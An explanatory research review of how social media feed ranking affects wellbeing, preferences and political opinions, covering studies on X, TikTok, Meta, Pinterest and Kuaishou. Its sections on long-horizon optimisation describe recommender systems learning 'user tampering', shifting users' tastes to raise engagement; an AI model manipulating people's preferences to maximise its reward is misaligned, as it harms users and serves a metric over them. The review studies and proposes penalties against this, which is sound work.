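Toxic posts can attract attention for different reasons, and only some of them seem to leave people worse off. In the field experiment, toxicity slightly raised engagement among heavy desktop users. The evidence on whether they would rather have avoided it is weaker because it comes from a survey task with a few posts.

In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) again hid toxic posts, this time for six weeks, from some of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. But those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of non-toxic content from another group had no such effect.

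The people who stopped seeing toxic posts also became lonelier. The increase was larger for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers rather than big accounts. The researchers suggest that hiding toxic posts also hid what people in the users' own circles were discussing and arguing about. Someone who keeps opening an ugly argument between her cousins may be keeping up with her family. This surprising result comes from a single experiment and needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that unpleasant posts are worthless to the people who read them.

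### The trouble with asking

Platforms can survey users about what they want instead of inferring it from behaviour, but few users answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Platforms can try to predict the missing answers, as Meta does with its survey model, but the accuracy of those predictions is limited by the quality of the answers they are based on.

What users say they want depends on how researchers ask. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gave participants one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. Participants then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this forces people to make trade-offs. The study counted a gap between stated and revealed preferences when someone engaged with low-quality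 news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. However, an equal split would give each post only 1.25 coins, so someone who gives a post one coin may be nearly indifferent to it.

People may also describe who they would like to be. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles, one trained to predict how much people "actually" wanted to read an article and the other how much they would "ideally" want to. The first was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the second an article with personal finance tips.

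Their main experiment had 6,488 participants, and for 2,504 of them the two recommenders would have chosen different articles. The researchers compared how these people responded to one recommendation or the other:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
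| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Critics of engagement can use these results to argue that the articles people most wanted to click left them feeling less well served. Defenders can argue that people enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, and may have called them time well spent because they felt they ought to. Recommending by actual preference also beat random choice on every measure, including whether people felt better off.

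Because the study gave each person only one article, it also does not show whether anyone would stick with a feed of finance tips for a month. Its "actual" recommender learned from what people said they actually wanted to read, so it only approximates a feed trained on clicks and watch time. *Human bias in algorithm design* sensibly recommends using stated preferences alongside behaviour.

### Whether heavy use is addiction

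Many people describe their own scrolling as an addiction, and US juries have begun to hear lawsuits that use the word. Researchers disagree about whether it fits, partly because they define it differently. Economists such as Allcott and colleagues use it to mean habit formation, where using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues found both in their experiment.

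The DSM-5, the main psychiatric diagnostic manual in the United States, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, which involves persisting despite harm and having difficulty stopping, but it does not list social media addiction. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), says her colleagues are divided. Some think compulsive use shares enough with recognised addictions, such as loss of control and withdrawal-like symptoms, to justify a diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that researchers have not replicated the findings and that many heavy users are not clinically impaired. Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously damages their lives.

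Research by Anderson and Wood, reported by Nature Asia (2025), suggests that news coverage describing frequent use as addiction may lead Instagram users to overestimate how addicted they are. If so, surveys that ask people whether they feel addicted partly reflect the coverage they have read.

People can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. In their experiment, the people paid to cut back reported slightly better well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

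Allcott and colleagues suggest judging a feature such as autoplay by asking whether users would choose it in advance. Two viewers may each watch videos for an hour tonight, and the feed will record the same engagement for both, even though one might gladly set aside an hour tomorrow for more of the same videos and the other would pay to have them blocked.

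## How recommendations change the preferences they learn from

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user's tastes as fixed and ask how well a platform can infer them. But people often grow to like what they see repeatedly. If a system shows someone renovation clips until she likes them, it will then treat her viewing as evidence of what she wants.

A feed can change people's preferences in two ways. The first is a feedback loop that nobody has to plan. The system shows people more of what they click on, they grow fonder of it, and their new clicks train the system to show still more. The second comes from long-horizon optimisation, in which engineers train a system to raise total engagement over a session or over months. If some users watch more after their tastes change, such a system may learn to show them whatever causes the change.

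### Feedback loops

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), a team from Facebook and Harvard, modelled the unplanned process mathematically in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. Their model system scores each item by taking the dot product of the user's and item's vectors, as X's retrieval step does. It converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, and it shows high-scoring items more often. After each response, it adjusts the user's vector to fit.

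The model's main assumption concerns the user. Each recommendation pushes her a little further in the direction she already leans, so she likes high-scoring items more often than the system predicts and low-scoring items less often:

**real chance of a like = predicted chance + sensitivity × scaling × drift**

Sensitivity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the user changes. The scaling term keeps the result between 0 and 1. Drift depends on the item's score, and it fades for items the user already has a firm opinion about. For a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, if an item scores 0.5, the system predicts a 62 percent chance of a like, but the real chance is 79 percent. If the item scores −0.5, the system predicts 38 percent, but the real chance is 21 percent.

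The first item then gets more likes than the system predicted, so the system raises its score. This strengthens the user's preference for the item, which raises the score again. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items are varied enough, this process never settles unless the user has no preferences at all. Anyone who starts with some preferences ends every round with stronger ones.

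They also ran simulations, some with 100,000 invented items and others based on real film and song ratings. Items gradually separated into those the user almost always liked and those she almost never did. The system increasingly picked from the 5 percent of items closest to her starting tastes. In another simulation, they labelled between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 items as problematic and gave users tastes that leaned towards them. However rare these items were, the system became increasingly likely to show them, reaching them through ordinary items that resembled them.

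These results depend heavily on how the model assumes users behave. Their real tastes always run ahead of the system's estimate, and they never get bored or pull back, so a system that misjudged someone would change that person's tastes to match its mistake. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume instead that people return towards their original opinions when they stop consuming recommendations. In their model, users can limit the drift by clicking less whenever their opinions have moved too far. We can't determine mathematically which assumption fits real people better.

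Facebook tested a remedy on its video feed. The researchers picked users for whom more than a quarter of recommended videos over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively less of this material relative to a comparison group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent.

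The experiment shows that a feed can recommend so many videos of one kind that it reduces engagement. But it did not measure preferences, so we don't know whether the feed had amplified them. People who get a quarter of their videos from one category may simply be tired of it.

### Moving on from an old interest

If feedback loops strengthen existing tastes, people should find it hard to show a system that their tastes have changed. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of this in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used a measure called barrier to exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had devised and tested on film ratings.

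The measure adds up a reader's ratings in a category, weighted by how well each book fits it, and calculates her usual range from her recent history. It then identifies readers who go from above their usual range to below it. Suppose a woman rates thrillers highly in January and poorly by September. Her barrier to exit is the total of her middling thriller ratings in between, which represents the effort it took to signal that her tastes had changed.

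The barrier rose over the two decades among the 50,626 readers whose ratings showed such a change, even after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books they had rated. He warns that the sample may be biased and that the measure may not capture how hard it is to change preferences. With so much data, even a small trend would be statistically significant.

The study is weak evidence about Amazon's recommender in particular. The data contain ratings but no recommendations, so the trend could come from any change in bookselling or reviewing over the twenty years. The measure also leaves out readers who never moved on, although they may have faced the highest barrier.

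### The sleep reminders

A randomised experiment on a live platform gives stronger evidence that a feedback loop can raise engagement contrary to its operator's stated purpose. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the company had 28 celebrities record friendly clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user's bonus ended once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

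During the campaign, which lasted about a week, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the bonus group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Total use stayed almost 1 percent higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the system had not shown some users enough celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. When those users responded to the reminders, the system updated its estimate of their interests and kept recommending related videos after the bonus ended.

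Changes in the feed support this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations was 3.9 percent higher for games than in the comparison group, 2.5 percent higher for anime, and 2.4 percent lower for books. The categories that gained most tended to be those already in celebrity fans' feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

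On this account, the system found a taste that users already had. The experiment recorded only what the app showed and what people watched, so it can't rule out that the campaign created the taste. The effect is also surprisingly large. The bonus led the app to show a reminder to only about 16 percent of the group, so the figures imply that one short clip almost doubled those people's late-night use.

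Still, users were randomly assigned, and the difference between the groups lasted for weeks after the bonus ended. The company's system seems to have learned how to keep people up by training on their responses to its requests that they go to bed.

### Training a system to look ahead

The ranking formulas described earlier add up a user's predicted responses to a single post. Researchers call such a system myopic because it ignores how the post will affect what the user does later. Reinforcement learning removes this limit by training software, through trial and error, to maximise its total reward over many steps. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Eating a power pellet earns few points but lets the player eat the ghosts afterwards, so a program trained to maximise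 its final score learns to eat the pellet.

Engineers describe the problem with four terms:

- The **state** is what the system knows at a given moment, such as a user's interests and her latest responses.
- The **action** is what the system does next, which in a feed usually means choosing an item to show.
- The **reward** is the number that training tries to raise, such as minutes watched.
- The **discount factor**, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a minute spent on the next item counts as 0.9 minutes and a minute spent on the one after that as 0.81. At 0, only the current item counts.

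Suppose a feed has a single user, who starts out moderate. She watches each neutral item for 1 minute. She watches her first intense item for only half a minute, but it gives her a taste for intense items, and she watches each later one for 2 minutes. Over ten items, she spends 10 minutes on a feed of neutral items and 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 minutes on a feed of intense ones.

A myopic system shows her the neutral item, because 1 is more than 0.5. What a long-horizon system does depends on its discount factor, written γ. If the feed never ends, neutral items are worth 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Intense items are worth 0.5 + 2γ/(1 − γ). The intense feed is worth more if:

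**0.5 + 2γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.5 + 1.5γ > 1, so the recommender does better by shifting the user whenever the discount factor γ exceeds one third. The threshold is almost exactly the same for a feed of ten items.

| Discount factor | Neutral feed | Intense feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18.5 |

This system makes its user's preferences more intense, although nobody designed it to. Its reward depends only on how many minutes she spends using it, and changing her preferences is the best way to increase that number.

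The example leaves out the risk that an intense item drives people away. But over ten items without discounting, the intense feed would still come out ahead on average unless more than 47 percent of users left after the first item. A bigger simplification is that the system is given the intense item's effects in advance. A real system would have to estimate them from data in which many other things affect how long people watch.

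### Simulations of user tampering

Between 2020 and 2022, several papers studied this incentive in theory and with simulated users. Krueger and colleagues (2020) described hidden incentives, which arise when a learning system can improve its results by changing the data it receives, even though its designers never intended it to. A feed's data come from its users, so the system can change the data by changing how those users think and behave.

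Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) called this behaviour "user tampering". As Sparr describes their work, they found that a simple reinforcement-learning system would learn to tamper with users' preferences if seeing opposing views made those users more polarised. Bail and colleagues reported such an effect among social media users in 2018. If more partisan users click more, a system could get more clicks by first showing people posts that annoy them, which would work like the intense item in the example.

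In his thesis, Sparr considers a case in which an operator deliberately rewards the system for changing users' political beliefs. He writes that he did not set out to prove that anyone was doing this, or that it was possible with the systems of the time.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents the most detailed of these simulations. It represents a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction appeal to her more. She chooses from a short list, usually picking something that appeals to her. The list also affects what she expects to see in future, and her tastes gradually shift towards those she expects the feed to satisfy.

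This last part adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Someone who moves to a town with ten football pitches and no tennis court may come to care more about football.

The researchers then gave the systems an incentive to shift users' tastes. Users choose less randomly when their tastes lie in certain parts of the circle, so a system can get more engagement by moving their tastes there. A myopic system and a long-horizon system each served users who all started with similar tastes.

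The table gives the results, including those for versions with a penalty. The first column of figures shows engagement. The next two show how well the items users chose matched the tastes they started with and the tastes they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random.

| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
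| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, which a company that looked only at engagement would have counted as a success. The system did this by gathering users into one small part of the circle, far from where they had started. The items they now chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes.

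### The trust region

Carroll and colleagues argue that before launching a new system, a platform should predict how it would change its users' preferences, check whether the changes look harmful, and if necessary train the system to avoid them.

The researchers trained a neural network to make the prediction, using 7,500 simulated histories that contained only what a platform can observe, which is the lists users saw and the items they chose. The network estimated users' tastes almost as well as a method that knew the simulation's true rules. It also predicted well how tastes would change under a random feed.

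Judging the shifts is harder, because people's tastes change anyway and often for the better. The researchers name two outcomes that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a harmful shift. Either users keep their original tastes, or their tastes change as they would under a random feed. They call the area around these outcomes a trust region, and the penalty grows as a system moves users further from it.

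With the penalty, the long-horizon system left simulated users much closer to both safe outcomes, even when the researchers trained it on their network's predictions instead of on the simulated users themselves.

The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was 30 percent lower than with the same system without the penalty, and 8 percent lower than with the ordinary myopic system.

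A random feed is an odd standard for how people would change if left alone, because it also influences them by showing whatever is most common. A trust region also can't separate good changes from bad ones. A woman who discovers a love of chess through her feed may move outside the region, just like a man whose feed has made him angrier. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

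They also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. The simulation therefore shows that such a system can learn to do this, but not how often real systems do.

### Long-horizon systems on live platforms

Companies have since tested long-horizon systems on tens of millions of people. Engagement rose, but none of the live tests described here shows that it rose because the systems changed what users want. The tests do show that the systems work and that the incentive exists. Such a system can also raise engagement without changing what users want, for instance by varying the videos so that people don't get bored.

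*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at Pinterest, an image- and video-sharing site, built to plan a whole session. The state is a summary of the user's interests plus her latest responses, and the action is choosing the next video. The reward is the predicted chance that she will save the video, and the discount factor is 0.75. The engineers trained the system on simulated users because experimenting on real ones could have made their feeds worse.

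The long-horizon system was tested on 40 million real users against a version that always picked the video with the highest immediate chance of a save. The long-horizon system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent, the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent, and saves by 3.69 percent.

In the two-state example, a discount factor of 0.75 is easily high enough to make shifting the user more rewarding. But the system had little chance to learn how to change anyone's lasting interests, because the simulated users' interests stayed fixed throughout each session and only the record of their recent responses changed. It could have learned which sequence of videos puts people in the mood to keep watching. It also gave little weight to distant rewards, since at 0.75 a reward ten videos later counts for less than 6 percent of an immediate one.

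*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tested. The system treats each pairing of a viewer and a creator as a relationship that can deepen over many encounters, however far apart. It sets a multiplier on the ranking score of the creator's videos, and its reward counts clicks, longer views, follows and gifts, which viewers buy for live-streamers.

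From July to October 2024, the company tested this system on live streams in its Kwai app, with more than 20 million users in the test group. Revenue rose by 38.64 percent, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. The number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37 percent. If most of the revenue came from gifts, the typical giver must have spent considerably more. On Kuaishou's main short-video feed, a version designed to increase watch time raised it by 0.131 percent.

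Of these systems, Kuaishou's comes closest to having the goal of changing its users, because its reward is higher when a casual viewer becomes a paying fan. Even so, the viewer may have found a performer she would always have liked, or become attached to him because the feed kept showing him to her, and revenue would rise in either case.

Pinterest has also rewarded its ranking models for longer-term results without using reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for in-session behaviour that predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones. They then trained ordinary ranking models to encourage that behaviour. One reward favours images that lead into what the engineers call a rabbit hole, where a user opens one related image after another and saves or downloads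 some of them.

Another reward goes to engagement with items unlike any of a user's established interests. When Pinterest gave these cases double weight in training, saves on the home feed rose by 0.42 percent, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 percent.

At Pinterest, pursuing long-term engagement broadened what people looked at, whereas Facebook's model predicted narrowing. The reward is explicitly designed to get people to take up new interests. But Pinterest counts an interest as new if it is missing from the company's records, even though the user may have had it for years.

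A platform could run a longer experiment to distinguish discovering preferences from changing them. It would randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-horizon system for several months, then show both groups the same unpersonalised selection and compare what they choose. A difference between the groups would not by itself show that the platform had manipulated anyone. The next section covers related evidence on the persistent effects of X's feed.

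### Short-sighted systems shift preferences too

If the incentive to change users comes from optimising for future engagement, one remedy is to keep systems myopic, so that they have no incentive to give up half a minute of viewing now for longer viewing later. Carroll and colleagues attribute this proposal to Krueger and colleagues, among others.

A myopic system can still change people by accident. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic system moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. The system in Facebook's model never plans ahead, yet it still drives tastes to extremes. In the two-state example, if the intense item holds a moderate user for 1.2 minutes instead of half a minute, a myopic system will show it immediately, and she will become intense.

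Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, compared several recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real-world data. They found that algorithms got more clicks partly by prompting users to choose items they had not favoured at first, and that a high click-through rate did not mean an algorithm had learned users' initial preferences better.

Looking ahead can even help a system protect users if its goal is right, because avoiding a gradual shift in their preferences also takes foresight. With the trust-region penalty, the long-horizon system in Carroll and colleagues' simulation kept people much closer to the safe outcomes than the myopic one did.

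A company can also optimise for users' later behaviour when its ranking model does not. Engineers who choose weights by how many users return will favour anything that brings users back, including changes in what those users want. They may never learn why the version they chose performed better. Wang and colleagues describe a similar method, choosing weights that improve measures of whether users return while holding immediate engagement steady.

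Measuring for longer can also reveal harm. Pinterest first tried penalising images that people opened and abandoned within a second, and the home feed's overall figures improved. The engineers 
discovered only after extending the measurement that less active users were engaging less and coming back less often. They then set a separate threshold of half a second for those users, and the decline disappeared.

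## What feed ranking does to political opinions

A feed can affect politics by changing which posts people see, what they think about an issue or how they vote. One of these changes need not lead to another. Someone who sees twice as many posts from a party may ignore them all, and someone who starts to worry more about immigration may vote as she always has. Researchers have often measured what feeds show people, but they have measured opinions in only a handful of large experiments and know very little about how feeds affect votes.

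### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) is a large study by Twitter of political posts in its own feed. When the company introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological one. The study compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline.

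The researchers counted how many people in each group saw a party's tweets between April and August 2020. A party's amplification is the percentage by which ranking increased that reach. At 0 percent, users of both timelines are equally likely to see the party's tweets, and at 100 percent, users of the ranked timeline are twice as likely to.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which contradicts the common belief that ranking favours extremists.

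When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, the difference between left and right disappeared. Overlapping audiences can explain this. Suppose a party's two politicians each reach 100 different people in a chronological feed, and ranking brings each of them 50 more, an amplification of 50 percent. If they gain the same 50 people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 250, or 25 percent. If they gain different people, it rises to 300, or 50 percent.

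The comparison was imperfect because people on the chronological timeline still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this made the effect of ranking look smaller than it was. They could not explain why the right did better, and they did not measure anyone's opinions. Milli and colleagues later found that Twitter's ranking favoured angrier and more partisan tweets.

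### TikTok before the 2024 election

Outsiders usually have no such comparison group, so they create their own accounts. A team at New York University Abu Dhabi did this on TikTok for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. For the next six days, they watched whatever came up in the For You feed.

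Lost internet connections and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, leaving only 323 of 567 usable. These produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified each video from its transcript, and a majority vote among their labels determined whether it was counted as political and which side it took.

In an audit of TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing side, most of which attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the audit team's own account of the project, reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 percent of the time.

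The researchers tested whether the Republican lean arose because Republican videos were more popular. They calculated what mix of videos the accounts would have seen if TikTok had chosen them in proportion to likes, comments, followers or other public measures. None of the 48 versions they tried came close to the lean they had observed. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), reports that most of these measures would have produced a slight Democratic lean.

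However, TikTok's formula also uses expected watch time, which outsiders cannot see. If viewers of both parties watched attacks on Democrats for longer than attacks on Republicans, engagement could still explain the lean.

The Republican channels that the accounts watched on the first day tended to belong to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. TikTok may have responded partly to that difference rather than to party alone. The main results cover only the 23 percent of distinct videos that had English transcripts, although the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a large sample of the others. The audit is good evidence that TikTok treated new accounts differently during that campaign. It is weaker evidence about people who have used the app for years and who skip videos that bore them and like ones they enjoy.

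### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed algorithm can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in Nature. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed called Following, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation.

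Researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. About 76 percent were already using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered a second survey.

This design amounts to two experiments. The first measures the effect of switching the algorithm on, by comparing 580 people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The second measures the effect of switching it off, by comparing 1,841 people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one with 1,918 who stayed on the ranked feed.

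The table shows the main results. The effects are in percentage points, and the researchers calculated them before rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
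| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. The first row shows how closely participants' priorities matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Participants could match partly, so the 4.7 points are a shift in the average score, not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

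With so many questions, some differences could arise by chance, so the researchers combined all the answers about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21.

The algorithm did not change which party people said they supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Someone could therefore come to see the investigations into Trump as an attack on democracy without feeling more Republican or disliking Democrats more. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

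### Accounts that stay followed

To find out what the algorithm had shown people, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. In the first survey, 784 people ran it.

Political posts made up 47 percent of the chronological feed and 50 percent of the ranked one. The conservative share rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent and the liberal share from 32.0 to 33.0 percent, so liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. The share of posts from news organisations changed more, falling from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

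These figures make it hard to say what changed people's minds. The participants may have responded to seeing about three more conservative posts in every hundred, to losing more than half of their news, or to activists' posts being more persuasive than reporters'. The experiment did not test these possible causes separately.

The researchers have a better explanation for why switching the algorithm off did so little: it had already changed whom people followed. People who moved to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists but not more liberal ones, even though the feed promoted both. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

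Suppose a man tries X's ranked feed in July, sees an activist's post about border crossings and follows her. If he returns to the chronological feed in September, he will still see everything she posts. The ranked feed still affects what he sees because it influenced whom he follows.

This could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names. The percentages in the table imply that about 32 of the 270 switchers followed a conservative account, compared with 23 of the 286 people who stayed. If only about one switcher in eight followed any conservative account, most had none to carry back to a chronological feed. Any lasting change in their opinions would need another cause, such as an argument they found convincing.

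### Doubts about the X experiment

People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. In this sample, they were slightly older and better educated than the others, and they used X more often and more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who like to control what they see may choose a chronological feed and also respond differently when they lose it.

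The difference between the effects of switching on and switching off is also less certain than the table suggests. For the question about Trump, the plausible range is 0.8 to 10.2 points for switching on and, based on the reported figures, roughly −3.6 to +1.6 points for switching off. The second range rules out a full 5.5-point reversal, but the two effects could both be around 2 points in opposite directions.

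About 85 percent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The researchers could check this for participants with the browser extension, and 89 percent of them were on the assigned feed. People who ignored the assignment would tend to make the effects look smaller. About a fifth of those who took the first survey did not take the second, but the dropout rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds.

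A more basic limitation is that the experiment tested only one platform in one summer. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the same experiment could produce a different result now. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), called the research rigorous but said it was still only a hypothesis that X has the same effect in other countries.

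### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on opinions came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any results. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who considered the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

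In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw considerably different content. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the switch had no significant effect on users' political knowledge, their views on issues, their feelings about the parties or whether they said they had voted.

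Another experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not measurably change. There was some evidence that they knew less about the news.

Meta has cited such results as evidence that its platforms do not polarise Americans. The results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Facebook was not running its usual feed. Fearing unrest after the election, the company made 63 emergency changes, known inside Meta as "break glass" measures. They included lowering the ranking of posts that its software flagged as likely to contain hate speech or claims of voter fraud.

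*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter to the journal Science in which five social scientists objected that the chronological-feed study had not accounted for these emergency measures. The study's researchers stood by their results. Thorp and Vinson, two of the journal's editors, discussed the dispute in *Context matters in social media* (2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors warned that the measures may have affected the study's conclusions.

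The emergency changes matter because the experiment compared a chronological feed with a temporarily calmer version of the ranked one. The usual ranked feed might have differed more from the chronological feed and had a larger effect on opinions, but outsiders cannot easily test this. Facebook had lifted some of the 63 measures by early December 2020. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes only 12 of the 63, and the public does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the others.

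### Filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the idea of the filter bubble in a 2011 book. He worried that personalisation would surround people with views they already held and hide everything else. Many people expect this to make users' opinions more extreme.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested both parts of this idea in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), another study from the Meta partnership. The typical American user got 50.4 percent of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from those on the other side. Most users were not in a sealed bubble, since only about a fifth got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side.

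Ranking appears to add to the separation between liberal and conservative audiences. According to Iyer, a study of political news on Facebook compared the stories that 208 million users could have seen with those that appeared in their feeds and those they clicked on or shared. The two audiences overlapped less at each step. Much of this separation came from pages and groups, which people choose for their politics more than they choose friends for theirs.

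Nyhan and colleagues tested whether such feeds change opinions by ranking posts from like-minded sources lower for some of 23,377 users over three months. The share of these posts in those users' feeds fell from about 54 to 36 percent. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources without a clear leaning, and few came from the other side. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including candidate evaluations and belief in false claims.

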